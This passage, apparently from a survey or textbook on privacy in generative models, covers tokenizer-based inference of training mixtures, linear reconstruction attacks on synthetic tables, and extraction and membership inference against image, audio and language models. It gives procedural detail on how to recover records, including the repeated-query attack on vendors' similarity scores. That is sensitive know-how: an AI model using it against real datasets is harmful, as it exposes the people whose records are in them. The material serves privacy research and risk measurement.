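Huang and colleagues also tried to infer how common three kinds of medical concern were in a set of 50,000 dialogues. They used only the counting attack, because it would have been hard to construct suitable data for shadow models for several properties at once. The table shows the errors in percentage points for whole-dialogue mode. The errors in brackets come from counting the output of the original model, before it was fine-tuned on the dialogues.

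| Concern | True share | Llama-1 | Llama-3 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 1.8 (3.5) | 0.6 (3.5) | 1.9 (1.8) |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 1.4 (4.2) | 1.8 (4.6) | 1.8 (9.6) |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 7.0 (9.9) | 4.6 (10.3) | 6.2 (9.9) |

The attack also worked fairly well for mental and digestive disorders in answer-only mode, with errors between 1.4 and 3.9 points. The researchers attribute this to doctors discussing the diagnosis in their answers, so even a model trained only on answers learns how common it is. Such training teaches the model much less about the patient's sex.

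The attack failed on childbirth, where even in the best case the attacker would have estimated about 6% instead of 10.6%, an error of 4.6 points. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the texts Llama-3 generated were about childbirth. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training had made it avoid such sensitive subjects. Safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 and Pythia, which were released without instruction tuning, also produced less than 1%. Fine-tuning raised the share but did not bring it close to the true one.

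These results are weaker evidence than the results for sex. Each diagnosis had only one true share, so the experiment cannot show whether the estimates would rise and fall with the composition. For mental disorders, fine-tuning Pythia did not improve the estimate. When asked directly, Llama-1 gave the share of digestive disorders to within 0.2 points, but this was probably luck, because its answer for childbirth was off by 9 points.

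### Sources of pretraining text

An outsider may instead want to know how much of a model's pretraining text was code or came from encyclopaedias. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) applied the counting attack to language models trained on known mixtures of four and seven sources. The researchers generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting each text from a single random token. A classifier trained on the original sources then labelled each text by source. For most sources, the resulting shares were close to the true ones.

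*Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) also starts from the shares in generated text, but proposes correcting them with data mixing laws, which are formulas that relate a training mixture to a model's performance on each kind of text. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), this turns the problem into a system of linear equations with the training shares as the unknowns. Suitable laws were not yet available for large models, so the 2024 paper used the uncorrected shares as a preliminary estimate.

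### How a tokenizer is built

Many companies keep their language model's weights secret but publish its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They publish it because they charge by the token and customers want to calculate the cost in advance. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a tokenizer can reveal the composition of its training text, which they recovered with a linear program much like Dinur and Nissim's.

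Most language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. The tokenizer's training program starts with text split into single bytes, which for English are single letters and punctuation marks. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs and joins the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere in the text. If "t" followed by "h" is the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token. The program then updates the counts and repeats, often 100,000 times or more. The published tokenizer includes these merges in order.

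An attacker can therefore learn from each entry in the list which pair was most frequent at that point. For instance, the 52nd merge of GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. Lines of code often end this way and ordinary sentences rarely do, so the training text must have included a lot of code.

### A mixture of two languages

Suppose an attacker knows that a tokenizer was trained on a mixture of English and French text. The attacker counts pairs in sample texts of each language. The figures below are invented and given per 1,000 pairs. The last column gives each pair's frequency in a mixture where the share of English is α.

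| Pair | English | French | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 | 2 + 28α |
| e + s | 12 | 22 | 22 − 10α |
| i + n | 21 | 11 | 11 + 10α |

Ignore all other pairs, and suppose that the merge list begins with "th", then "es", then "in". Because "th" came before "es",

2 + 28α ≥ 22 − 10α, so α ≥ 0.526

Joining "t" and "h" does not change the counts of the other two pairs. Because "es" came before "in",

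22 − 10α ≥ 11 + 10α, so α ≤ 0.55

Three merges are enough for an attacker to place the share of English, α, between 52.6% and 55% without seeing any of the training text. Not every comparison narrows the range, however. "th" also came before "in", but this shows only that α is at least 0.5, which the attacker already knew.

In general, let αᵢ be the share of language i and c(i, p, t) the frequency of pair p in the attacker's sample of that language after the first t − 1 merges. If the tokenizer's next merge is the pair m, then

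Σ αᵢ · c(i, m, t) ≥ Σ αᵢ · c(i, p, t), for every other pair p

The inequalities are linear in the unknown shares, so they form a linear program. But because the attacker's samples are not the actual training text, some inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow each inequality to be violated by some amount and look for the shares that minimize the total violation, much as Dwork, McSherry and Talwar did in their version of Dinur and Nissim's attack.

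The full program can have tens of billions of inequalities. Hayase and colleagues solve it with a small subset, add any others that the solution violates, and repeat until it violates none. This takes a few minutes in easy cases and up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

### Accuracy and assumptions

The researchers trained 100 tokenizers for each setting, each on 10 gigabytes of text mixed in known, randomly chosen proportions. The attacker had up to 1 gigabyte of sample text for each category. The table converts their results into typical errors in percentage points. The simpler methods either sort the tokens by language or measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each language.

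| Mixture | Random guessing | Best simpler method | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 5 sources, such as books and Wikipedia | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The method works best for natural languages because their frequent letter pairs differ greatly. English books and Wikipedia articles share most of their vocabulary, so the attacker has to rely on slight differences in frequency.

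The very small errors also depend on the attacker's samples coming from the same source as the training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in 10 languages but gave the attacker Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 points. Even with matching samples, the error rose to 0.9 points for tokenizers that start from whole characters instead of bytes. The attacker must also list the categories that make up the text, although the estimates remained much better than guessing when the researchers left up to 50 of the 112 languages off the list.

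In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the linear program on equal mixtures of four categories with samples from different collections. The average relative error was 9.1% for languages and 15.1% for kinds of text. Each true share was 25%, so these errors are about 2 and 4 percentage points. The linear program's relative error was also 9.1% on the tokenizer of SmolLM, one of the few released models whose training text is public.

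Their own method relies on a token's position in the vocabulary, which roughly predicts how common the token is. They measure this relationship on texts they have and use it to estimate the frequency of every token in the hidden text, which the linear program does not do. They then divide each token's share among the languages or sources in which it usually occurs. The relative error was about 3% for the mixtures of languages and 6% for SmolLM.

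### Commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues applied the linear program, with 116 categories, to the tokenizers of well-known models up to 2024. They estimated that GPT-2's training text was 99% English, which fits OpenAI's statement that it had filtered the text for English. They also estimated that code made up 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5 and 58% for the first versions of Claude, and that 39% of GPT-4o's training text was in languages other than English.

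The results for Meta's Llama show how hard such estimates are to check. Meta reported that 4.5% of the model's training text was books and 82% came from two large collections of web pages. The attack estimated 23% books and 11% web pages. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta used a larger share of books to train the tokenizer than to train the model, because books have a more standard vocabulary. But the attack is less accurate for tokenizers that start from characters, as Llama's does, and the attacker's samples may not have matched Meta's text, so part of the difference could come from the attack.

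A tokenizer may not come from the company that uses it. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so an attack on the original merges would reveal information about OpenAI's text. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges and estimated that 48% of the text used to produce them was not in English. That estimate describes the text Meta used to extend the tokenizer, which need not resemble the text it used to train the model.

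### A few shares and n bits

Like Dinur and Nissim's second attack, the attack on tokenizers uses a linear program to combine many imprecise facts about totals, but the two attacks solve for very different unknowns.

| | Database | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | n secret bits, one per person | Up to 116 shares, which add up to 1 |
| Published facts | A count for each query, to within E | The most frequent pair at each step |
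| Attacker's prior knowledge | Who is in each subset | How frequent each pair is in each category |
| Source of error | The curator's changes to the answers | Differences between the attacker's samples and the training text |

With so few unknowns, the attacker has far more inequalities than needed. Each unknown also has a much larger effect on the counts. Suppose the training text in the English and French example is 10 billion bytes long. If the share of English rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the text gains about 280,000 occurrences of "th". If the occurrences were independent, chance would typically change the total by about 13,000, so the increase would stand out. It would stand out more in a longer text, because the effect of composition grows in proportion to the length, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of the length.

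One person's contribution does not grow with the text. A 1,000-byte forum post adds about 30 occurrences of "th" however long the rest is, and 30 is negligible beside 13,000. The merge list is also too short for anything like Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction. Each merge is a pair of existing tokens, which takes at most about 36 bits to record, so a list of 200,000 merges contains at most about 7 million bits. If the owner had decided by coin toss whether to include each of a billion documents, no attacker could recover most of those decisions from the list.

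A tokenizer can reveal that its training text included a particular dataset. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained shadow tokenizers with and without the dataset and compared them with the target tokenizer. The order of the merges hardly helped, because one dataset barely changes the order of common pairs. Checking the target's vocabulary for tokens distinctive of the dataset worked better, with an AUC of 0.77 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

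*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains the result with a simple model in which a string becomes a token once its frequency passes a threshold. Common strings pass it with or without the dataset. A string that is frequent in the dataset but rare elsewhere may pass only because of the dataset, so its presence in the vocabulary is evidence that the dataset was in the tokenizer's training data. Tong and colleagues cite "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's data, which became a token in OpenAI's tokenizers.

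## Hidden attributes reconstructed from synthetic tables

Dinur and Nissim's attack applies most directly to generators of tables. A synthetic table has columns such as age, occupation and marital status, and every combination of their values defines a counting query. An attacker who knows these details about the real people can work out whom each query covers, which the outsider with the face generator could not do.

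Attackers sometimes know such details because agencies publish the same survey in several forms. For example, the US Census Bureau has released one household income survey both as individual records and as a synthetic table that adds confidential tax data.

### From synthetic rows to a linear program

*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) describes a four-step attack. It assumes an attacker who holds m synthetic rows and knows everything about the n people in the original data except one secret bit each. The attacker knows nothing about the generator.

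1. List queries that combine two known attributes with the secret, such as "married, employed and has HIV".
2. Estimate the answer r to each query from the synthetic rows.
3. Find numbers t₁, …, tₙ, each between 0 and 1, that make the total discrepancy as small as possible:

   Σ over queries of | r − Σ φ(zᵢ) · tᵢ |

   where φ(zᵢ) is again 1 if person i meets the query's condition and 0 if not.
4. Round each tᵢ to 0 or 1.

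The third step minimises the discrepancies, as Dwork, McSherry and Talwar's program does, because the attacker has no error limit E to rely on. Nobody added noise on purpose, so the errors are the differences the generator left between the synthetic table and the original.

In the second step, the attacker can use what they already know to reduce those errors. Suppose they know that 200 of the 1,000 real patients are married and employed. A synthetic table of 10,000 rows has 2,200 such patients, 242 of whom have HIV. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 24.2 patients with HIV, but it also gives 220 married, employed patients, which is 20 too many. The attacker can instead apply the synthetic HIV rate of 11% to the known 200 patients, which gives an estimate of 22. Against one generator, this correction raised the attack's accuracy by 11 percentage points.

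Queries on two known attributes plus the secret worked best. One known attribute gave about 100 queries, too few to determine 1,000 unknown bits, while two gave about 5,000. Three gave more than 100,000, but each of those queries covers fewer people and has a larger relative error.

### A secret decided by coin toss

An attacker can often guess a person's hidden attribute without learning anything from that person's record. For example, if the synthetic table shows that most nurses are women, an attacker who guesses that a particular nurse is a woman will usually be right, even if the generator was not trained on that nurse's record.

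Annamalai and colleagues rule out inference from population patterns by changing the data before they train the generator. They pick a person whose known details are unique in the dataset and replace that person's secret bit with the result of a coin toss. Population patterns can't predict a coin toss, so an attacker who ignores the person's own record will be right half the time, and any accuracy above 50% has to come from that record.

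They ran this test 500 times for each generator, with 1,000 original records each time. The hidden attribute was a person's sex in the American Community Survey data and the type of fire unit in San Francisco emergency call records. The attack worked best on RAP, a program that adjusts synthetic rows until their counts match the original's. The table shows the attack's accuracy against RAP beside the largest typical sampling error in a count, 0.5n/√m. For comparison, √n is about 32 records for n = 1,000.

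| Synthetic rows (m) | Sampling error in a count | Accuracy, survey | Accuracy, emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 50 records | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 | Up to 16 records | 72% | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | Up to 0.5 records | 87% | 95% |

The attack improves as the sampling error falls below √n, as the theorem suggests. The results match the theorem only roughly, because Dinur and Nissim's √n threshold applies to random subsets of about half the people, and most of these queries cover far fewer. An owner who tests a small synthetic table and then releases a large one from the same model will underestimate the risk.

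RAP is unusually easy to attack because Annamalai and colleagues set it to match the same kind of count that the attack uses. The attack also worked on BayNet, which models each column as depending on a few others. It failed on CTGAN, a GAN for tables, where accuracy stayed near 50% even with a million rows. But CTGAN's tables were also poor, with counts on three attributes in the survey data off by 66% on average, compared with 1% for RAP. No generator in the main comparison kept the average error below 20% while holding the best attack below 60% accuracy. A differentially private version of RAP with ε = 10 reduced the attack's accuracy to chance on the survey data but made the errors in the counts larger.

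### Fourteen attacks on thirteen kinds of table

*SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) compares fourteen attacks on tables that thirteen methods produced from five datasets. Eleven of the methods generate artificial rows and two edit real ones. The attacker knows a few quasi-identifiers of each target, such as age, sex and education, and tries to infer the target's other attributes. Most of the attacks train a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict a hidden column from the known ones, then apply it to real people.

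Plain accuracy would reward an attacker for always guessing the most common value. The researchers therefore weight each correct guess by n/count(v), where n is the number of training records and count(v) is the number with the value v. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people have low incomes and 100 have high ones. A correct guess of "low" earns 1.11 points and a correct guess of "high" earns 10, so each group is worth 1,000 points in total. An attacker who guesses "low" for everyone is right 90% of the time but scores only 50%. With C possible values, always guessing the most common one scores 100/C percent.

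The table gives the scores, averaged over all the hidden columns, for one of the stronger attacks, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). The census data had 10,000 training records, and the diabetes data, from a US health survey, had 1,000.

| Method | How it makes the table | Census | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | No attack, for comparison | 10.5 | 42.5 |
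| CTGAN | GAN | 21.2 | 42.4 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion model | 38.9 | 75.1 |
| Synthpop | Decision trees, one column at a time | 28.8 | 46.9 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | Differentially private counts | 16.0 | 42.3 |
| MST, ε = 10 | Differentially private counts | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | Differentially private counts | 25.4 | 44.2 |
| Cell suppression | Deletes rare records, publishes the rest | 52.3 | 58.6 |

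The method used to generate the synthetic table affected the score much more than the choice of attack did. On the census data, the random forest attack scored between 16 and 52 depending on the method, while the three best attacks on any one table were usually within three points of each other. The strongest attack overall, which also uses correlations among the hidden columns, averaged 28.2, compared with 26.5 for the random forest.

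Golob and colleagues also ran the linear program in eight tests on yes-or-no attributes, and in each test at least one ordinary classifier did better. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the benchmark keeps the real secret values and uses small synthetic tables. With real values, a classifier can gain accuracy from patterns in the population, which would be useless if the values were assigned by coin toss. Annamalai and colleagues had also found that older attacks beat the linear program with 1,000 or 10,000 synthetic rows, and that the linear program did better only with 100,000 or more.

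### Why a larger ε stops mattering

Golob and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for six differentially private generators. A larger ε allows a generator to use less noise. On the census data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added between 5.7 and 11.4 points to the average score of three attacks. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 had a smaller effect, changing the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points.

For a table with 15 columns, MST chooses 14 pairs of columns that link all 15 together. It counts how often each combination of values occurs in each pair, adds noise to the counts, and generates rows that fit them. A larger ε makes the counts more exact, but the rows still reflect only the relationships between columns that the 14 pairs contain or imply. In Dinur and Nissim's terms, the error E keeps shrinking, but the set of queries stays too small to determine individual records. For one hidden column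 in the census data, a person's relationship to the head of the household, the attacks' average score rose from 39.5 at ε = 0.1 to 54.2 at ε = 1, but was still only 54.9 at ε = 1,000.

Scores did not level off for two of the generators, AIM and PrivateGSD. They kept rising almost entirely because of one attack, which uses each pair of columns separately and so improves as the synthetic data reproduces those pairs more exactly. The researchers did not test neural networks trained with differential privacy. They cite earlier work in which membership inference against MST kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Membership is a single bit per record, and a release can reveal it without revealing the relationships among many attributes.

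### Memorisation and population structure

A high score in the benchmark can mean that the generator memorised people's records or that it learned how attributes are related in the population. To distinguish the two, Golob and colleagues run each attack on both training records and held-out records from the same population.

Suppose an attack uses a hospital's synthetic table to guess whether patients have diabetes from their age, weight and blood pressure. It guesses correctly for 740 of 1,000 patients in the generator's training set, and for 720 of 1,000 other patients of the same hospital. The generator was not trained on the second group's records, so it cannot have leaked them. It evidently learned that older and heavier patients are more likely to have diabetes. Only the gap of 2 percentage points suggests that being in the training set exposed anyone.

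The next table shows the results for guessing whether a person in the census data had a high income, with all other attributes known and 1,000 training records. Guessing at random would score 50.

| Method | Training records | Held-out records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
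| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |

Only TabDDPM and the two methods that publish edited real records showed a gap between attack success on people in the training set and on people outside it that chance could not explain. For all the other methods, nearly all the attacks' success came from the structure of the population. Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal almost the same amount about people outside the training set, but TabDDPM reveals much more about the people in it. The problem shrinks with more training data. On the diabetes data, the random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 with 1,000 training records to 47.7 with 100,000, close to the 42.2 from always guessing the most common value.

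Guessing attributes from population structure is the same task as imputation, which fills in missing answers in surveys and medical studies. Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans argued in 2022 that many attribute inference attacks on trained models are only imputation. Golob and colleagues extend the point to synthetic tables, where their random-forest attack is essentially a standard imputation program fitted to the synthetic rows. Some successes are trivial. For example, one of the best-reconstructed columns in the census data is a numerical code for the person's level of education, which the attacker already knew in words.

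Good guesses about real attributes are therefore weak evidence that a generator answers queries accurately enough for Dinur and Nissim's theorem to apply. Their attack uses the query answers, not patterns linking the bits to known attributes, so it would recover the bits even if each had been set by a coin toss. A classifier that has learned only population-level patterns would get about half of those random bits wrong. A correct guess by the classifier that Anna has diabetes may still harm her, but leaving her record out of the training set would not have protected her.

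*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) takes a third approach, comparing guesses based on a synthetic table with guesses based on fresh real records from the same population. SMOTE and Avatar are generators that build each row by mixing the values of similar real records. Their synthetic rows predicted most of the original people's attributes better than the fresh records did, which is hard to explain unless the tables carried information about those particular people. For a related generator, Simulant, the fresh records usually predicted better.

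The gap in the memorisation test is an average, so it can miss a few badly exposed people. Golob and colleagues selected the 10% of census records with the most unusual combinations of known attributes. Against TabDDPM, the random forest scored 3.4 times as high on these people as on everyone else, and about seven times as high on American Indians and Alaska Natives as on white people. Few synthetic rows resemble a person with rare characteristics, so those that do are likely to derive from that person's record. MST spread the risk much more evenly.

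### Privacy scores as a query interface

Companies that sell synthetic data software often test each table before release to check that its rows are not too similar to real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined twelve such companies and found three common tests. One counts the synthetic rows that are identical to a training record. Another measures the distance from each synthetic row to the closest training record. The third divides that distance by the distance to the second-closest record. A table passes if its rows are no closer to the training data than a held-out set of real records is. Some companies also show customers the scores as evidence that the data are anonymous.

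These scores are exact answers to questions about the training data. Suppose a customer submits 10,000 synthetic rows and the score shows that 12 match a training record. The customer then resubmits the table with an added row containing Anna's details. If 13 rows now match, Anna is in the training set. To learn her diagnosis, the customer can submit her other details with each possible diagnosis and see which version produces the extra match. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that both attacks always succeed and take seconds. In Dinur and Nissim's terms, the company answers counting queries about a single person with E = 0.

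They also built an attack that needs no prior knowledge of anyone:

1. The attacker generates many synthetic rows and looks for unusual ones.
2. The attacker submits an unusual row together with many copies of a common row whose distance is already known. From the combined score, they work out how far the unusual row is from the nearest training record.
3. A distance of zero means that the row is a real record. If the distance is small, the attacker changes one column at a time and keeps the changes that reduce it, until it reaches zero.

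The attack targeted outliers, records unlike most others in the training data, and recovered between 78% and 100% of them across five datasets and five generators. For the full census data, generating rows and checking for matches recovered 5% or less of the outliers from four of the five generators. Correcting the rows that nearly matched raised this to between 78% and 90%.

Training the generator with differential privacy did not stop the attack. On a smaller version of the census data, the attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers with ε as low as 0.1, because the scores compare synthetic rows with the training data directly and without noise. The attack also recovered about 79% of all the training records when the "generator" filled each column with random values. That program had learned almost nothing about the data, so the information must have come from the scores.

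The attack depends on submitting altered tables thousands of times. When Ganev and De Cristofaro allowed only one table and one set of scores, they recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the smaller census dataset, with many false matches, and none in the other datasets. They argue that repeated access is realistic because companies advertise unlimited data generation and often install the software on the customer's own computers. Ganev worked for one of the vendors at the time. After the researchers contacted two companies, one stopped offering similarity filters alongside differential privacy, and the other added differential privacy as an option.

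### Composition in the same tables

An attacker who has enough accurate counts to reconstruct individual secrets already has the dataset's composition. In the linear attack, the queries include the number of people with HIV in every combination of marital status and employment. These groups do not overlap and together include everyone, so adding up the estimates gives the total number of people with HIV without solving a linear program. Counting the synthetic rows labelled "HIV" is usually even simpler. The vendors' tests would not detect this leak because they compare individual rows, not the share of each value in a column.

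A synthetic table can reproduce the composition of the original data accurately without allowing reconstruction. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a simple generator that draws each column separately, using the share of each value in the original data. With 1,000 rows or more, its output matched these shares, including those for the secret attribute. The attack was still right only half the time, because the table contained no connection between the secret and anything the attacker knew.

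Golob and colleagues trained on random samples of public data, so, as with Hu and Pang's tables, accurate shares alone do not show that a synthetic table reveals more than the population share. But they also measured the distance between the shares in each synthetic table and those in its training set (zero means identical shares), and compared it with the distance between two real samples.

| Table compared with the training set | Distance between shares | Random-forest score |
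|---|---|---|
| Another real sample | 0.014 | – |
| CTGAN | 0.089 | 21.2 |
| TabDDPM | 0.016 | 38.9 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 0.101 | 16.0 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 0.007 | 24.1 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 0.002 | 25.4 |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1,000 | 0.001 | 21.8 |

TabDDPM's shares are about as close to the training set's as those of another real sample would be, so they reveal little about its composition beyond what the population would. MST's shares are closer than that when ε is 10 or more, so its table reproduces chance features of the particular 10,000 records. The memorisation test found no significant gap for MST at these settings, although it used only 1,000 training records. MST can therefore reveal a dataset's composition more precisely than knowledge of the population would, without measurably exposing the people in it.

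## Generated samples that reproduce training records

A generator can also expose people without accurately revealing the training set's composition, because it releases individual samples as well as answers to counting queries. If 300 of 1,000 generated faces are male, that count reflects thousands of training photographs, but one of the 300 faces may be a near-copy of a single photograph and expose the person in it.

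### Publishing half the records

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, half of whom have a secret bit of 1. It picks 5,000 patients at random, publishes their records in full, and answers every counting query by doubling the count among those 5,000. For a query that covers a random half of all the patients, the true count is about 2,500, and the doubled count is typically off by about 43. Over the 1.8 million queries of the linear-programming attack, the largest error is about 220 records, more than twice √n, which is too large for the attack's guarantee to hold.

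The attack that asks about every subset also fails. One subset contains exactly the patients who have a 1 and whose records the hospital held back. The true count for that subset is about 2,500, but the hospital answers 0, so E is at least n/4. A bound of 4E mistakes then does not rule out the attacker being wrong about everyone.

Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan (2025), in *Intro to Membership Inference Attacks*, give a formula for what an attacker can expect to recover when a curator answers from k of the n records and a share p of the people have a 1:

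share of bits recovered ≈ k/n + (1 − k/n) · max(p, 1 − p)

The attacker learns the bits of the k people whose records were published and guesses the more common value for the rest. With half the records published and p = ½, the attacker gets 75% of the bits right, compared with 50% from guessing. This is far from the near-complete recovery that Dinur and Nissim call a privacy failure, but the hospital has still published the full records of 5,000 people, and anyone who knows a patient's age and postcode can look for the matching row.

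Publishing only the doubled counts would hardly help. If the attacker asked Dwork and Yekhanin's n queries, the calculation would return a 2 for each patient in the chosen half who has a 1, and a 0 for everyone else. Each 2 would reveal with certainty that the patient has a 1. Passing the theorem's noise test therefore does not establish privacy for the hospital or for the generator that memorised half of its training photographs.

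### Copies in image generators

Real generators copy much less than half of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested seven ready-made generators trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures. They drew about a million images from each generator and counted the training pictures that had a near-copy among them. Because any two pictures of blue sky look alike, they counted a generated image as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training picture compared with the next closest.

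The two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, and the five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. Better generators tended to reproduce more, but quality does not explain the whole difference, since the best GAN had the same FID as the best diffusion model and reproduced half as many images. One possible reason is that diffusion training adjusts the network to restore training images from noisy versions, while a GAN's generator receives information about them only through the discriminator.

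Duplication in the training set makes copying much more likely. The researchers searched Stable Diffusion's output for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training set of 160 million. They found 94, mostly of images that appeared at least 100 times. Google's Imagen, a larger model with a smaller training set, copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. It also copied three of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once. A similar search for the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set found no copies. Duplication is not the only cause of copying, because in a separate test on CIFAR-10, removing 5,275 near-duplicates reduced the number of copied images only from 1,280 to 986.

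The researchers identified the CIFAR-10 copies by comparing generated images with the training set. Outsiders normally do not have the training set, but this offers less protection than it seems to, because *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to find likely copies using a single finished model, without the training set or any captions.

### Dataset size and training time

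Whether a diffusion model copies its training data also depends on training time. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces and checked the generated faces for copies during training. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

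With the standard network, the generated faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training photograph. With 10,000 photographs, the owner can therefore stop training anywhere between about 100,000 and 3 million steps and get good faces without copies. With about 330 photographs, copying begins as soon as the faces become good. Larger networks reached both points sooner.

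The delay persisted when the researchers used every photograph at every step, so it doesn't occur just because each photograph in a large dataset comes up less often in training. They attribute it to the shape of the function the network has to learn. A function that reproduces every training image exactly is very irregular, and networks learn smooth approximations first.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also finds that the time before copying starts is proportional to the number of training examples. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), this largely explains why large models rarely copy, since training them long enough to do so would exceed any reasonable budget. However, the rule describes a dataset as a whole, and Stable Diffusion still reproduced heavily duplicated images, as Imagen did the three unusual ones.

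Some images in a dataset are more likely to be copied than others. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained a model on 10,000 CelebA photographs until 29.2% of its output consisted of copies. They used 40 labels, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick", to estimate how typical each photograph was. The model copied typical photographs earlier in training than unusual ones. The same pattern appeared with artificial strings that contained no duplicates, so removing repeated records does not eliminate the risk of copying.

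A typical face shares its features with many others, which may help a network reproduce it early. The unusual images that Imagen copied seem to conflict with this, as does Nasr and colleagues' finding that the most unusual CIFAR-10 pictures were the easiest targets for membership inference, but these are different measurements. Membership inference tests for the effect of one record, which is easier to detect when no other record resembles it.

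### Copies in language models

A language model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity averages about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits per 1,000-token document. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and with more data they increasingly learned general patterns instead.

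A model can still copy a few passages exactly when the average is this low. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia on a million passages from each of six sources, using each passage once. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They left out passages the original model could already complete.

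| Source of the passages | Share reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Computer code | 2.56% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 4.09% |
| Company emails | 4.59% |

The rate for emails is about 300 times the rate for web pages. The researchers attribute much of the copying of emails and conversations to duplicates and standard templates. A copied email footer may not expose anyone, so these percentages overstate the number of people affected. In another family of models, making the model ten times larger multiplied the rate by 2.5 to 7, depending on the source.

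*Position* (2025) argues that people have overstated the danger of exact copying from pretraining data, especially for text that appears fewer than four times. Borkar and colleagues' results for web pages and books fit that view. The higher rates for emails and conversations matter more to a data owner such as a hospital, which would fine-tune a model on a small private collection full of standard phrases.

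### Membership without copies

A model can also reveal that a record was in its training set without reproducing it. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that, under its assumptions, membership inference against a GAN gets harder as the training set grows. Measurements on other kinds of generator are consistent with this. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, attacked four models that generate sound or music. No attack achieved an AUC above about 0.55 on three of the models, but the best attack reached about 0.70 on the fourth, which had only 46,000 training clips.

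Evidence that is too weak for one recording can still be strong for a collection. The researchers averaged membership scores over many clips and compared this with the average for clips they knew the model had not been trained on. For the model with the small dataset, only 20 clips were enough to establish that a collection was in the training set. The other models required 300 to 900. Like a counting query, the test pools many records and reveals a fact about the dataset's composition. But it needs a comparison set from the same source, and few artists have made 900 recordings.

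In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) used images of handwritten digits to test whether GANs still leak less than diffusion models when both are trained with differential privacy. The table gives the AUC of membership inference, with the FID in brackets. The adaptive GAN varies how often its discriminator is updated during training.

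| ε | GAN | Adaptive GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74 (5.1) | – | 0.75 (3.1) |
| 10 | 0.53 (39.7) | 0.51 (18.6) | 0.60 (14.1) |
| 5 | 0.50 (101.8) | 0.49 (34.1) | 0.55 (30.2) |
| 1 | 0.49 (183.2) | 0.48 (73.2) | 0.52 (72.9) |

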